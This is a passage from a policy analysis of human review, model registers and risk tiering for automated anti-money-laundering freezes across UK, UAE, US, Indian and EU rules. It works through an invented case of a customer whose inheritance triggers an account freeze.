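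The note's strictest provisions cover "high-impact decisions", which materially affect a customer's access to financial products or services. Hadef & Partners gives credit approvals, prices and insurance claims as examples. A frozen account fits the definition at least as well. However, neither the firm's briefing nor Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* mentions any provision on AML alerts, freezes or the tipping-off rule. The note appears to cover AML restrictions only through its general wording, which leaves the conflict between explanation and secrecy unresolved.

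Customers should be able to ask for a human review or an explanation, challenge the decision and correct inaccurate data. The note also describes how closely people should supervise the software:

| Model | What the person does | Could a bank use it for freezes? |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves or rejects each recommendation | Yes |
| Human on the loop | Monitors software that acts alone, and can step in | Doubtful, because the note has routine tasks in mind |
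| Human out of the loop | Nothing directly | No, because it is only for low-risk, non-material processes |

Hadef & Partners think fully automated credit or insurance decisions are unlikely to meet the central bank's expectations if no human can intervene. By the same reasoning, a bank might let software freeze an account in an emergency if someone is monitoring it and the customer can get a review. On that reading, the UAE is somewhat stricter than the UK, where no one has to monitor individual decisions until a customer asks.

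The note's most unusual feature is an alternative for customers who don't want AI to make decisions about them. The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* (2026) reports that this alternative should be available. Pinsent Masons describes a weaker expectation that firms should consider an opt-out where appropriate, given the risk to the customer.

A complete opt-out from automated processing would defeat the purpose of AML checks, because launderers would use it. A narrower opt-out could work, in which software would keep monitoring the customer's payments but a person would decide on any restriction. Customers who had asked in advance would then get human review before the decision instead of after it. Few customers would ask, since most don't expect their bank to suspect them of a crime. The bank would still need an emergency power to stop a payment while it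 found a reviewer.

Boards and senior managers are accountable for what the systems do, including systems from outside vendors. Hadef & Partners advise giving the board regular reports on complaints, incidents, bias tests and declining model performance. They also say the central bank expects bias tests at least once a year and after material changes. Complaints don't cover customers who never complained, so the board should also ask how many accounts the software froze and for how long.

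### A freeze on a Friday evening

Suppose Rahman's bank is British and software alone freezes her account at 6 p.m. on Friday, 4 December 2026. Her rent is due on Monday. She phones at once and asks for a person to review the decision.

Under the ICO's draft, the bank must act without undue delay and within a month, by 4 January 2027. If the case is complex, it may take two more months, until 4 March, as long as it tells her why before the first deadline. These are outer limits, and a bank that leaves a simple case untouched for four weeks while a customer can't pay her rent has surely delayed unduly. But no rule requires the bank to have a reviewer on duty at the weekend.

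How much Rahman can contest depends on how much she can guess about the bank's suspicion. The tipping-off rule may stop the bank from naming that suspicion, but the bank can still ask about the 60,000 euros. It can probably also tell her that software restricted the account and that she may ask for human review. Rahman can then reply with her father's will, argue that a total freeze is excessive, and ask the bank to release enough for the rent. But she can't rebut a suspicion about her brother that nobody has mentioned to her.

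A reviewer who reads the will on Monday morning may be satisfied and lift the freeze. If the suspicion remains, the law on reporting can keep the money frozen. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead with a suspicious transaction. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal starts a further 31 days, which a court can extend. A faster human review wouldn't shorten either period. If the bank asks on Friday, the first period ends on 15 December and the second could last until mid-January.

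| Route in Britain | What Rahman can contest | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Request under Article 22C | A significant decision made by software alone | Within one month, or three if the bank extends the deadline |
| Complaint to the bank | Any restriction | Generally 15 business days for payment services, or 35 in exceptional cases |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | How the bank treated her | After the bank's final reply or deadline; almost half of all cases take less than three months |

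All of these routes are too slow to get Monday's rent paid, unless the bank moves much faster than it has to. A customer in the UAE is in a similar position. Neither law firm mentions the guidance note setting a deadline for human review, so she would have to rely on the complaint rules in the CBUAE's consumer protection regulation, which, unlike the note, binds banks.

### Should review come before or after the decision?

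Speed is the main argument for letting software act first, because a mistaken hold is easier to undo than an instant payment to a fraudster. Review on request also saves work, because staff don't have to examine restrictions that nobody disputes.

A later review can be more accurate as well as cheaper when a restriction depends on facts outside the bank's data. A reviewer who looks at Rahman's account after she has replied, rather than before the freeze, sees the will as well as the two odd payments.

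All of this depends on innocent customers asking for a review. Many won't, because they don't know they can, assume the bank must be right, or open an account elsewhere instead. In the Dutch survey mentioned earlier, nearly two in five people didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

The invented bank from the beginning shows how much this matters. Its software flags 9,990 innocent customers and 900 launderers, and its reviewers clear 90% of the wrong flags they see. Suppose, to take an extreme case, that the bank treats every flag as grounds for a freeze:

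| When people review | Innocent customers whose cases get a review | Innocent customers still frozen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before every freeze | 9,990 | 999 |
| After, if 50% ask | 4,995 | about 5,495 |
| After, if 5% ask | about 500 | about 9,540 |

If only 5% of the innocent customers ask for a review, about 9,490 still have frozen accounts, even if better evidence lets the reviewers clear everyone who asks. If everyone asks, the later review leaves the same 999 people with frozen accounts as the earlier one, but the other 8,991 have to go without their money until they are cleared. A real bank would freeze far fewer accounts, but the proportions would be the same.

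The need for speed can justify acting before a person has looked at the case, but not waiting for a complaint before reviewing it. Britain's rule for the police already allows an automated decision to take effect in secret but requires a person to reconsider it soon afterwards. A bank could similarly let software freeze an account at once and have an analyst review every freeze by the end of the next working day. This would take as many reviews as checking each case beforehand, and the bank would need weekend staff to help a customer whose account was frozen on a Friday. Under the ICO's draft, the original freeze would still count as solely automated because the analyst reviewed it only after it took effect. Rahman would therefore get a review without asking and keep her right to request another once she had found the will.

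## Model inventories and risk tiers in the United States, India, Canada and Singapore

While the British and Emirati rules focus on decisions about individual customers, bank supervisors in some other countries expect a bank to know which models it runs, rank them by risk, test them and name the people responsible for them. This can protect more customers than reviewing cases one at a time, because correcting one model changes thousands of decisions. But it doesn't help a wrongly restricted customer if the software that flagged her isn't on the bank's list of models, or if the bank doesn't count her loss among the model's risks.

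### The American guidance of April 2026

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on models on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the general guidance on model risk from 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for AML compliance. The new guidance has no section on money laundering, so AML models now come under the same principles as a bank's other models. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

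SR 26-2 is not binding, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. However, a footnote adds that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. An examiner therefore shouldn't fault a bank merely for having no model register. But if a broken monitoring model goes unnoticed because it wasn't on a register, and the bank fails to report suspicious payments as a result, the examiner can act on that failure.

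The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does things a traditional community bank doesn't. A small bank that opens accounts by app and relies on a vendor's software to screen everyone could easily fit that description, but its management has to decide whether it does.

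### Which software counts as a model

The Federal Reserve and the other two regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method or system that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules, if no such theory underlies its design or use.

A machine-learning system that gives Nadia Rahman, the translator with the inheritance, an 87% probability of suspicious activity is clearly a model. A rule that holds any transfer of more than half of a recent deposit can stop her payment just as effectively, but it probably isn't a model.

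The boundary can be unclear because banks often choose the thresholds in their rules by statistical testing. Suppose one bank analyses three years of alerts and finds that a threshold of 50% catches most of the suspicious cases, while another picks 50% because it is a round number. The rules are identical, but the first bank could reasonably conclude that a statistical theory underlies its rule and put it through validation. The second could leave its rule off the register and skip validation, even though it never tested the threshold.

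Name-screening software raises a similar difficulty. It produces a numerical score for how closely two names match, but whether it applies a statistical theory depends on the product. A cautious bank would list all of these tools in its inventory anyway. The regulators expect a bank's ordinary risk management to cover systems outside the guidance, but they let the bank decide how.

### Ranking models by exposure and purpose

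SR 26-2 doesn't set up numbered tiers. It gives banks a test of materiality, which determines how much oversight a model needs. Materiality has two parts:

- Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. The bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio the model covers.
- Purpose is the nature and importance of what the model does. The regulators generally regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements, or manage its financial risks, as riskier than others.

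A bank then considers inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. A complicated model that has little effect may need little supervision, and so may a simple one. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

A large bank's main transaction monitoring model should rank near the top of the risk tiers because it covers every customer and the law requires monitoring. The purpose test lists regulatory models alongside financial risk models, which makes it harder to argue, as the Wolfsberg Group does, that financial crime models belong in a different tier.

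None of this depends on what happens to people the model wrongly flags. The regulators define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and don't specify whose. Rahman's unpaid rent is a financial consequence, so a bank could count it. But exposure concerns the bank's decisions, and the regulators' examples of harm include losses and errors in financial statements, so a compliance officer will ordinarily take the guidance to mean harm to the bank.

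Ranking models by the number of customers they cover can give a different order from ranking them by the harm their mistakes cause. Suppose the invented bank with 1,000,000 customers has one model that sorts the alert queue and another that recommends closing accounts. The sorting model uses data about every customer, while the closure model scores 2,000 people a year, so the sorting model covers 500 times as many customers. If the closure model wrongly recommends closure for 10% of the people it scores and staff follow every recommendation, 200 people a year lose their accounts by mistake. Most mistakes by the sorting model only make somebody wait longer. The bank could still rank the sorting model higher without departing from SR 26-2.

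The bank could also reach a better answer under the same guidance by treating a closure as a business decision that the model's output strongly influences. The guidance permits this but doesn't encourage it.

### What the American register contains and who tests the models

The regulators describe a model inventory as common industry practice. It covers models in use or under development, and should contain enough information to understand their individual and combined risks. SR 26-2 does not list required fields or mention retired models. If Rahman disputes a freeze two years later and the bank has since replaced the model, the bank may have deleted the old model's entry without departing from the guidance.

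A bank generally validates a model before first using it. In urgent cases it may use the model before validation, with extra controls such as limits on its use. No fixed interval applies to later validations. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance doesn't require them to validate their models every year.

The guidance divides validation into three kinds of work. Validators examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what happened, and check over time whether it still performs as expected.

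Comparing a model's output with real outcomes is the hard part for AML, because banks seldom learn who was guilty. The usual substitute is to compare it with analysts' views on whether the alerts were suspicious, but those analysts have already seen the model's output. A more independent measure would be how often the bank lifted a freeze after hearing from the customer. If it froze 400 accounts and lifted 120 of the freezes after customers sent documents, at least 30% of the freezes might have been avoidable. The bank would have to collect that figure on its own initiative.

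SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need expertise, enough independence and enough standing in the organisation. European regulators want similar qualities in a person who reviews a customer's case, but the challenger examines the model and may never open a customer's file. The US regulators care more about how rigorous the work is than where the validators sit in the organisation.

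Many banks buy their AML software, and vendors often keep the code and training data secret. Regulators still expect the bank to validate the product, using its own staff or outsiders. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* includes in sound practice understanding the vendor's design, development data and performance, and documenting any adjustments the bank makes. These adjustments matter a great deal in AML because a bank that lowers the vendor's alert threshold may double the number of innocent people it flags without changing the vendor's model.

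### An AI agent that investigates alerts

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text or other content. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores payments.

A bank might use an agent built on a language model to investigate its alerts. The agent would read the customer's file, search the news, write a summary and recommend whether to close the case or escalate it. The guidance covers the model that raised the alert on Rahman but not the agent that investigates her.

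This can make the register misleading. In the invented bank, the monitoring model flags 900 of 1,000 launderers, so its register entry shows a recall of 90%. Suppose the agent wrongly recommends closing 20% of those cases, and analysts accept its advice. The process as a whole then catches only 720 launderers, or 72%. The validation report on the monitoring model is still correct, but the loss happens at a stage that the register may not include. The register could also miss errors that harm innocent customers, if the agent writes persuasive summaries that lead analysts to freeze their accounts.

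The regulators expect banks to consider how models affect one another, but the agent isn't a model for that purpose. The exclusion doesn't permit or prohibit anything. The bank must still meet its duties under the Bank Secrecy Act, and under the footnote it chooses the appropriate controls for the agent.

There is a sensible case for waiting to write detailed rules for agents. Much of SR 26-2 suits models that turn defined inputs into a number, and the same tests would be hard to apply to an agent that may search different websites each time. Detailed rules written too early could commit banks to the wrong tests. But agents do the work that analysts used to do, so waiting leaves the systems that replace human judgement with the least specific guidance. A bank that uses an agent should list it in its model inventory, record which version of the language model it runs on, and test it on old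 cases where the outcome is reasonably clear.

In April the OCC announced that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". A request for information is only a step towards guidance, so banks can't treat it as a standard.

### What American law offers the customer

SR 26-2 doesn't entitle Rahman to a notice, an explanation or a human review. Banks still set their own criteria for closing accounts, and the secrecy of suspicious activity reports limits what staff may tell her.

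In the United States, pressure to treat customers individually comes mainly from the campaign against "debanking", which means refusing or closing accounts, often over the customer's politics, religion or line of business. Federal policy calls for individualised, risk-based decisions. The EU court reasoned similarly about the man OTP banka turned away because of a list match, though the American campaign has a different political origin.

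According to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), a US Attorney's Office, a regional office of federal prosecutors, reportedly opened investigations into alleged debanking on its own initiative and is coordinating with the OCC. The subpoenas reportedly required banks to name people they had allegedly debanked and explain why they had closed the accounts. The government is reportedly considering whether the banks' conduct broke laws such as the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989.

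This makes the record of each closure valuable to a bank. A file that contains only "score above 90" shows that the bank applied a policy, not that anyone considered the customer. A note that Rahman received 60,000 euros, sent 45,000 abroad the next day and failed to answer two requests for documents is much easier to defend. It would also help whoever handles her complaint. However, she may never see the note, and an investigation into her bank wouldn't by itself reopen her account.

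### The Bank of America penalties

The risk of large penalties is a familiar reason for American banks to worry about failing to detect criminals. On 13 October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America, the country's second-largest bank. The Treasury called this the third-largest penalty in its history.

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) fined Bank of America $1.2 billion, and the OCC fined it $750 million. FinCEN credited the OCC's $750 million towards its own penalty, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. The bank also agreed to pay $11.6 million to OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, which brings the total to $1,211.6 million. Wiseman and Amiri (2026), in *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine*, compare the case with settlements of roughly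 $4 billion with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2023 and about $3 billion with TD Bank in 2024.

Bank of America admitted that it had wilfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act. *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026) details the Treasury's account of the failures. The bank's transaction monitoring system did not properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions, so the bank filed large numbers of suspicious activity reports late. It failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, including over $1 billion that involved priority risks such as Chinese money laundering networks and fraud. The bank also did too little due diligence on the accounts it held for foreign financial institutions.

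The OFAC settlement covers 475 apparent violations. People under sanctions could make payments and withdraw money because the bank had calibrated its sanctions alerts poorly. The bank was slow to update its watchlists after OFAC added names, and it sent payments through blocked banks because of technical and human error. OFAC judged the violations non-egregious.

Most of these failures lie in the parts around a model, which a short register entry can easily omit:

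| Failure | Record that might have exposed it earlier |
|---|---|
| Transactions without proper monitoring | The accounts and payment types that feed each system |
| Poorly calibrated sanctions alerts | The threshold, the reason for it and the latest test results |
| Late watchlist updates | The version and time of the list in use |
| Late suspicious activity reports | The time between alert, conclusion and filing |

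A record helps only if somebody acts on it. The OCC had already issued a cease-and-desist order against the bank in December 2024, citing late reports and the bank's failure to correct a previously identified deficiency in customer due diligence (OCC, 2024).

Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, paid a $7.5 million fine over missed suspicious activity reports without admitting or denying wrongdoing. It had delegated most of its AML work to Bank of America's group-wide programme, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. The programme's Event Processor software combined alerts into groups and gave each group a risk score. Such scores can influence which alerts are investigated, though a bank might put the software in a low risk tier because it does not detect anything itself.

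The FinCEN order requires the bank to work with a third party on a lookback, which is a search of old transactions for suspicious ones it missed. The bank must also undergo an independent review of its monitoring, due diligence and data governance. The lookback should catch crimes the bank overlooked, but it could also bring some innocent customers under suspicion years later, because a reviewer who has just seen a $1.2 billion penalty has little reason to leave a doubtful transaction unreported. The Treasury's account describes only failures to stop crime or sanctioned people, and no cases in which the bank restricted a customer by mistake.

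### India's guidance of December 2026

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), issued guidance on model risk on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that the guidance applies to commercial banks, small finance banks, co-operative banks, payments banks, finance companies and credit information companies, among others. Its main principles match those in the June draft, RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026). The finer details here come from the draft, so a bank should check them against the final wording.

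A 2024 draft covered only credit models. When it opened the consultation, the RBI (2026) said it had widened the scope because firms now use models for many kinds of decisions. The June draft does not mention money laundering, but it applies to every model a firm uses, including those that screen and monitor customers.

The draft lists principles that firms "should" follow, and the RBI's binding directions prevail if the two conflict. Unlike the American regulators, the RBI doesn't promise to refrain from criticising firms that depart from the draft. The draft has no equivalent of the $30 billion mark, though firms may adapt the principles to their size and risks.

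The RBI's definition of a model is much broader. It includes rules and other computational tools that materially affect decisions, whether or not the firm regards them as models. The RBI gives the example of a spreadsheet that calculates the price of a loan. The spreadsheet is only a mathematical tool until the firm uses the result to set the customer's interest rate, at which point it becomes a model. By that reasoning, the fixed rule that stopped Rahman's transfer is a model because it affects her payment, regardless of how the bank chose the threshold.

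### The Indian register

The draft would prohibit a firm from using any model that isn't in the register. For each model the firm should record at least:

- the owner, developer, validator and approver;
- the risk tier and intended use;
- the other models that feed it or depend on it;
- the main findings from validation, monitoring and audit.

The third item would be useful for AML because the score from an onboarding model often feeds a monitoring model, whose alerts may feed an agent. If the onboarding model wrongly rates freelancers as risky, the register would show which other models the error affects.

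A separate log records versions, changes and approvals. The register and log should allow the bank to identify which version flagged Rahman on a given day. Retired models and their documentation stay in the register for at least ten years after the bank stops using the models, even as a backup. A customer who learns the facts late, perhaps through a court case, could still find out what the bank had known about the model. The minimum list does not include how many customers a model restricts or how many of those restrictions the bank later lifts.

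### When harm to customers can raise the tier

The Indian draft bases a model's tier on its materiality, its complexity and other factors, such as regulatory ones. Materiality includes the model's potential effects on consumers as well as its importance to the firm's business and finances. For AI, the firm should also consider how much it relies on the output and how much autonomy it gives the model. A model that freezes accounts by itself should therefore rank higher than the same model used only to advise an analyst.

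The RBI adds an instruction that affects the arithmetic. Firms shouldn't let one factor dilute another, so a low score for complexity, for example, must not pull a highly material model down too far. Many firms calculate tiers by averaging scores, which does exactly that. Suppose a bank scores a simple rule that freezes accounts from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Importance to the business | 2 |
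| Financial effect on the bank | 1 |
| Effect on customers | 5 |
| Complexity | 1 |

The average score of 2.25 would put the rule in a low or middle tier, while using the highest score would put it in the top tier because of its effect on customers. The RBI doesn't prescribe either method, but always using the highest score may put too many models in the top tier. A reasonable compromise is to place any model that can cut off a customer's access to money in at least the second-highest tier, whatever its other scores.

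The tier determines how often and how thoroughly the firm validates the model, how closely the firm monitors it and who approves it. The board's risk management committee must approve high-risk models, and the firm reviews every tier at least once a year. Directors would therefore have to approve the software before it could freeze accounts like Rahman's, although they wouldn't see her case.

Under a separate consumer clause in the draft, a firm should not use any model that "harms consumer". The clause is so broad that it's hard to apply. Even the best monitoring models harm some innocent people by flagging them, so a literal reading would rule out every monitoring model. The RBI presumably means harm that the firm could avoid or that the model's purpose doesn't justify, but a firm would have to decide for itself which harms those are.

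The same clause requires firms to deal with complaints about "consumer facing" models. A chatbot is clearly one, but a monitoring model works out of the customer's sight, so a bank could argue that the clause doesn't cover Rahman's complaint about the alert. That would be odd, because she can't opt out of monitoring the way she can stop using a bad chatbot.

### Vendors and human oversight in India

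A firm remains accountable for the outcomes of models it buys. It must arrange its own independent validation even if the vendor supplies a certificate. Under the draft, the contract should give the firm enough technical documentation for that validation, and give both the firm and its supervisor audit rights. If the vendor won't disclose enough about an AI model, the firm should limit its use or find another way to control the risk.

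The draft also puts every third-party model under enhanced oversight by the board's risk committee, whatever its tier. This is probably too much. If a bank has 120 such models and the committee meets four times a year, the committee would have to consider 30 at each meeting. Time spent on trivial ones, such as a tool that checks postal addresses, would leave less for the model that freezes accounts.

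The RBI's provisions on human oversight of AI are more detailed than anything in SR 26-2. Firms need a way to override or switch off a model, and people should periodically review its decisions for anomalies. The RBI wants firms to take account of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, and of decision fatigue. Reviewers should understand the model well enough to challenge it, and firms should periodically examine the reviewers' interventions and overrides.

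These provisions still don't require a person to review each restriction. A firm may have a person approve every decision, have one monitor the system, or choose some other arrangement. Customers who deal directly with an AI system should be able to switch to a human on request. This would get Rahman past a chatbot, but the person who answers might not be able to lift the freeze.

### How the registers differ

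The two regimes can produce different registers for the same bank. Suppose a fixed rule holds Rahman's transfer, a machine-learning model scores her as suspicious and a language-model agent writes up the case. All three belong in the register under the Indian draft, but only the scoring model clearly does under SR 26-2.

| | United States: SR 26-2 | India: June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Outside, unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them | Inside if they materially affect decisions |
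| Generative AI | Outside | Inside, with extra controls |
| Register contents | Enough to understand the risk | Minimum list of fields |
| Retired models | Not mentioned | At least ten years |
| Basis for ranking | Exposure and purpose, alongside inherent risk | Materiality, complexity and other factors; for AI, also reliance and autonomy |
| Harm to customers | Not a named factor | A named part of materiality |
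| Approval of the riskiest models | The bank decides | Risk committee of the board |

Neither requires firms to send the register to the regulator, whereas Nigerian firms must notify their central bank of every AML system they use.

Canada's Guideline E-23 and Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management also deal with models rather than single decisions. The table does not cover them, so a bank operating in either country should check the current text on the points where the American and Indian approaches differ, especially whether fixed rules and AI agents count as models and whether harm to customers can raise a model's tier.

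An international bank could keep one register to the Indian specification and use it in the United States too, since SR 26-2 does not prevent a bank from listing more than it has to. The extra work is modest for fixed rules, which rarely need the full validation that a machine-learning model does. For each rule, the bank would have to record what it does to a customer, the reason for its threshold, and how many of the people it stopped had done nothing wrong.

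## A worked example: the register entry and decision log for one frozen account

A model register and a decision log are easier to judge with the fields filled in. Suppose Nadia Rahman, the translator with the inheritance, has her account in an EU country, and her bank freezes it on Tuesday 14 September 2027, two months after the EU's AML regulation starts to apply. The bank, its systems and all the figures are invented.

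Three systems can affect her. A name matcher compares customers and payees with sanctions lists. A machine-learning model monitors payments and can hold a payment by itself. A language model summarises each case for the investigator.

### Scoring the three systems

The bank scores each system from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for harm, reliance and complexity. Harm is how badly a mistake can hurt an innocent customer. Reliance is how far staff follow the output without checking it against anything else, and complexity is how hard it is to see why the system produced that output.

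A system goes in tier 1, the strictest, if it scores at least 4 for both harm and reliance. Other systems with a harm score of 3 or more go in tier 2, and the rest go in tier 3. A complexity score of 4 or 5 adds a point to the reliance score, because people struggle to check an output they can't trace. Low complexity doesn't subtract any points, so a rule that freezes accounts can't be moved out of tier 1 just because it is simple. India's draft is also meant to prevent this.

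| System | Harm | Reliance | Complexity | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions name matcher | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transaction-monitoring model | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Case summariser, first attempt | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Case summariser, corrected | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A customer could lose her whole account because of a false sanctions match, but an analyst first compares the customer's date of birth and address with the list, and that check doesn't depend on the matcher. The scores cover only harm to customers. Nobody looks at the names the matcher fails to flag, so the bank relies on it almost completely to avoid breaching sanctions. The bank should score that risk separately and use the stricter of the two tiers, which would probably move the matcher to tier 1.

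The bank first gave the summariser a harm score of 1 because it can't hold a payment or freeze an account. This overlooks how its mistakes reach customers. The analyst reads the summary when checking for the monitoring model's mistakes, so an error in the summary can cause the analyst to miss one.

The summary in Rahman's case includes the sentence "The customer has not explained the source of the funds." This is true, but only because nobody has asked her. An analyst in a hurry will take it to mean that she refused to answer, and a test for factual errors would not catch the problem.

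Small effects of this kind add up. In the invented bank with 1,000,000 customers, reviewers clear 90% of the 9,990 wrong flags and uphold the other 999. If slanted summaries lead them to clear only 85%, they uphold about 1,499, or 500 more, with no change to the monitoring model. If reviewers still cleared 90%, the monitoring model would have to flag 50% more innocent people (14,985) to cause the same increase. The five-point drop is a guess, and good summaries might improve decisions by leaving analysts more time to phone customers. Until the bank has measured the effect, tier 1 is the safer choice.

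Article 69(2) of the EU's AML regulation requires firms to assess transactions against any relevant fact they know or possess. If a summary leaves out such a fact and the analyst reads nothing else, the bank may be in breach. In its June draft, the RBI asks for controls against hallucinations (false statements that a generative model produces), even where the model's output only indirectly drives a decision.

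Having a person make every decision isn't enough to justify a lower tier, though a vendor might argue that it is. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI reject a similar argument. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the draft, because it can't change the system's purpose. India's draft lets a bank consider how much it relies on a model, which is fairer to a bank whose analysts do check the output. Since any bank can claim that its analysts check, this one should lower the summariser's reliance score to 2, and so its tier to 2, only if its logs show that analysts regularly open the payments and documents behind the summary.

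### The register entry for the monitoring model

In the tables below, "EU" means the AML regulation, "Nigeria" means the Central Bank of Nigeria's standards and "India" means the RBI's June draft guidance. The draft's paragraph numbers may change in the final text. Only the EU rules bind Rahman's bank, but a bank could use the others as examples for fields that EU law doesn't require.

| Field | Entry | Rule that asks for it |
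|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of transaction monitoring | India, paragraph 22 |
| Purpose | To find payments that may involve money laundering; not for lending or marketing | India, paragraph 22 |
| Version | 4.2, in use since 2 August 2027 | India, paragraph 41 |
| Data | Payments over the past 24 months, declared income, occupation, countries of payer and payee | None; EU Article 76(5)(a) limits the data but doesn't require a list |
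| Connected models | Uses the customer risk score; sends alerts to the summariser | India, paragraph 22 |
| Tier | 1 | India, paragraph 22 |
| Last validation | 21 June 2027, by the model risk team; passed, on condition that automatic holds end after 24 hours | India, paragraph 22, for the main findings |
| Known weaknesses | Wrongly flags self-employed customers 2.4 times as often as employees; can't recognise one-off sums such as an inheritance | India, paragraph 22, if validation, monitoring or an audit found them |
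| Restrictions it can trigger | A hold on an outgoing payment for up to 24 hours; can't freeze or close an account | None |

The last field matters most to customers, but none of the three regimes requires it. Without it, nobody can check the harm score, which depends on what the bank lets the model do. If a manager extended automatic holds from 24 hours to a week, the model would become much more harmful even though its version number stayed the same. The bank should review the tier after any such change.

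Rahman, a self-employed customer with a one-off inheritance, fits the register's entry on known weaknesses almost exactly. But the analyst who handles her alert is unlikely to look in the register. The bank could show the weaknesses on the alert screen, which might prompt someone to ask about the money before freezing the account.

### The log of the freeze

| Field | Entry | Rule that requires it |
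|---|---|---|
| Alert | 14 September, 09:12: most of a large deposit leaving within a day | Nigeria, clause 5.9 |
| Inputs | 60,000 euros from abroad on 13 September; order to send 45,000; declared income of 38,000 a year; little earlier activity | EU, Article 77(1) |
| Model version | Monitoring model 4.2; summariser release of 30 August | None for a single decision |
| Score and main reasons | 0.87, with a threshold of 0.80; speed, share of the deposit sent on, size relative to income | Nigeria, clause 5.5 |
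| Temporary hold | 09:12, by software, on the transfer only | Nigeria, clause 5.9 |
| Reviewer | Analyst 17, from 15:20 to 15:31 | Nigeria, clause 5.7 |
| Evidence seen | Summary, both payments, customer profile; no contact with the customer | EU, Article 77(1)(b) |
| Decision | 15:31: freeze the whole account | Nigeria, clause 5.7 |
| Grounds | "Rapid onward transfer, source of funds unexplained" | Nigeria, clause 5.7 |
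| Notice to the customer | 16:10, in the app: account restricted, please prove the source of the 60,000 euros, how to ask for a review | None in the AML regulation; payment law may add one |
| Challenge | 16 September, 11:40: Rahman sends her father's will and a notary's letter | None; EU Article 76(5)(c) gives a right to challenge but doesn't require a record |
| Final outcome | 22 September, 10:01: a second reviewer lifts the freeze and releases the transfer | Nigeria, clause 5.7 |

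The AML regulation clearly requires only two of these twelve fields. Under Article 77(1)(b), the bank must also record the result of its assessment, meaning whether the payments were suspicious, but it doesn't have to record why it froze the whole account. The GDPR's general duty to demonstrate compliance fills part of the gap but doesn't specify any fields.

The analyst's grounds include "source of funds unexplained", which closely follows the summary, but the evidence field records no contact with the customer. A supervisor who sampled this case and read the two fields together could tell within a minute that the analyst had wrongly treated the lack of an explanation as suspicious when nobody had asked the customer for one. If the log had contained only the decision and its grounds, the freeze would have looked reasonable.

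The log has no field for alternatives, and nothing in it shows whether the analyst considered a milder measure, such as extending the hold on the 45,000 euros and leaving the other 15,000 available for rent. Such a field would take a few seconds to fill in and would make the analyst consider at least one alternative.

### What Rahman may see

On a strict reading, the tipping-off rule in Article 73 covers the alert, the score, the reasons for it and the analyst's grounds, because they are all part of the bank's assessment of Rahman's payments. If the bank filed a report on 15 September, the log would also contain a reference to it, and she must not see that reference either.

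The bank can safely show Rahman her own payments, the date and extent of the restriction, the documents it asked for, what she sent and the outcome. The grounds for the restriction are harder to share, because the analyst's note contains the suspicion. The bank could keep two fields, one for the internal grounds and one for the reason it gives her, such as "We need proof of where the 60,000 euros came from." That reason has to be true as well as safe to share, because if the analyst's real concern were her brother, a request about the deposit would send her looking for the wrong documents.

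The layout of her copy can also reveal that the bank has filed a report. If the line "withheld for legal reasons" appears only in those cases, customers' lawyers will soon learn what it means. Every restricted customer should get a copy with the same lines, whether or not there is a report.

Article 77 requires firms to keep these records unredacted, so the bank needs one complete log, from which it produces a shorter copy for the customer. Article 73 allows disclosure to the competent authorities, so a supervisor could compare the two versions and check that the bank has withheld only what it must.

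### How long to keep the log

Under Article 77(3), a bank keeps its due diligence documents, assessments and transaction records for five years after the customer relationship ends, or after it refuses an applicant. It must then delete the personal data, unless another law sets a different period. In individual cases, authorities can require the bank to keep the material for up to five more years.

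The five-year retention period starts when the customer relationship ends, so the bank can hold records for much longer than five years after the freeze. If Rahman keeps her account until 30 June 2040, the bank keeps its assessment of her payments until 30 June 2045, almost 18 years after it cleared her. If it had closed her account on 30 September 2027, it would have to delete the assessment by 30 September 2032. The bank should store the final outcome next to the alert and stop cleared alerts from raising risk scores, or the 2027 mistake could count against her in 2035.

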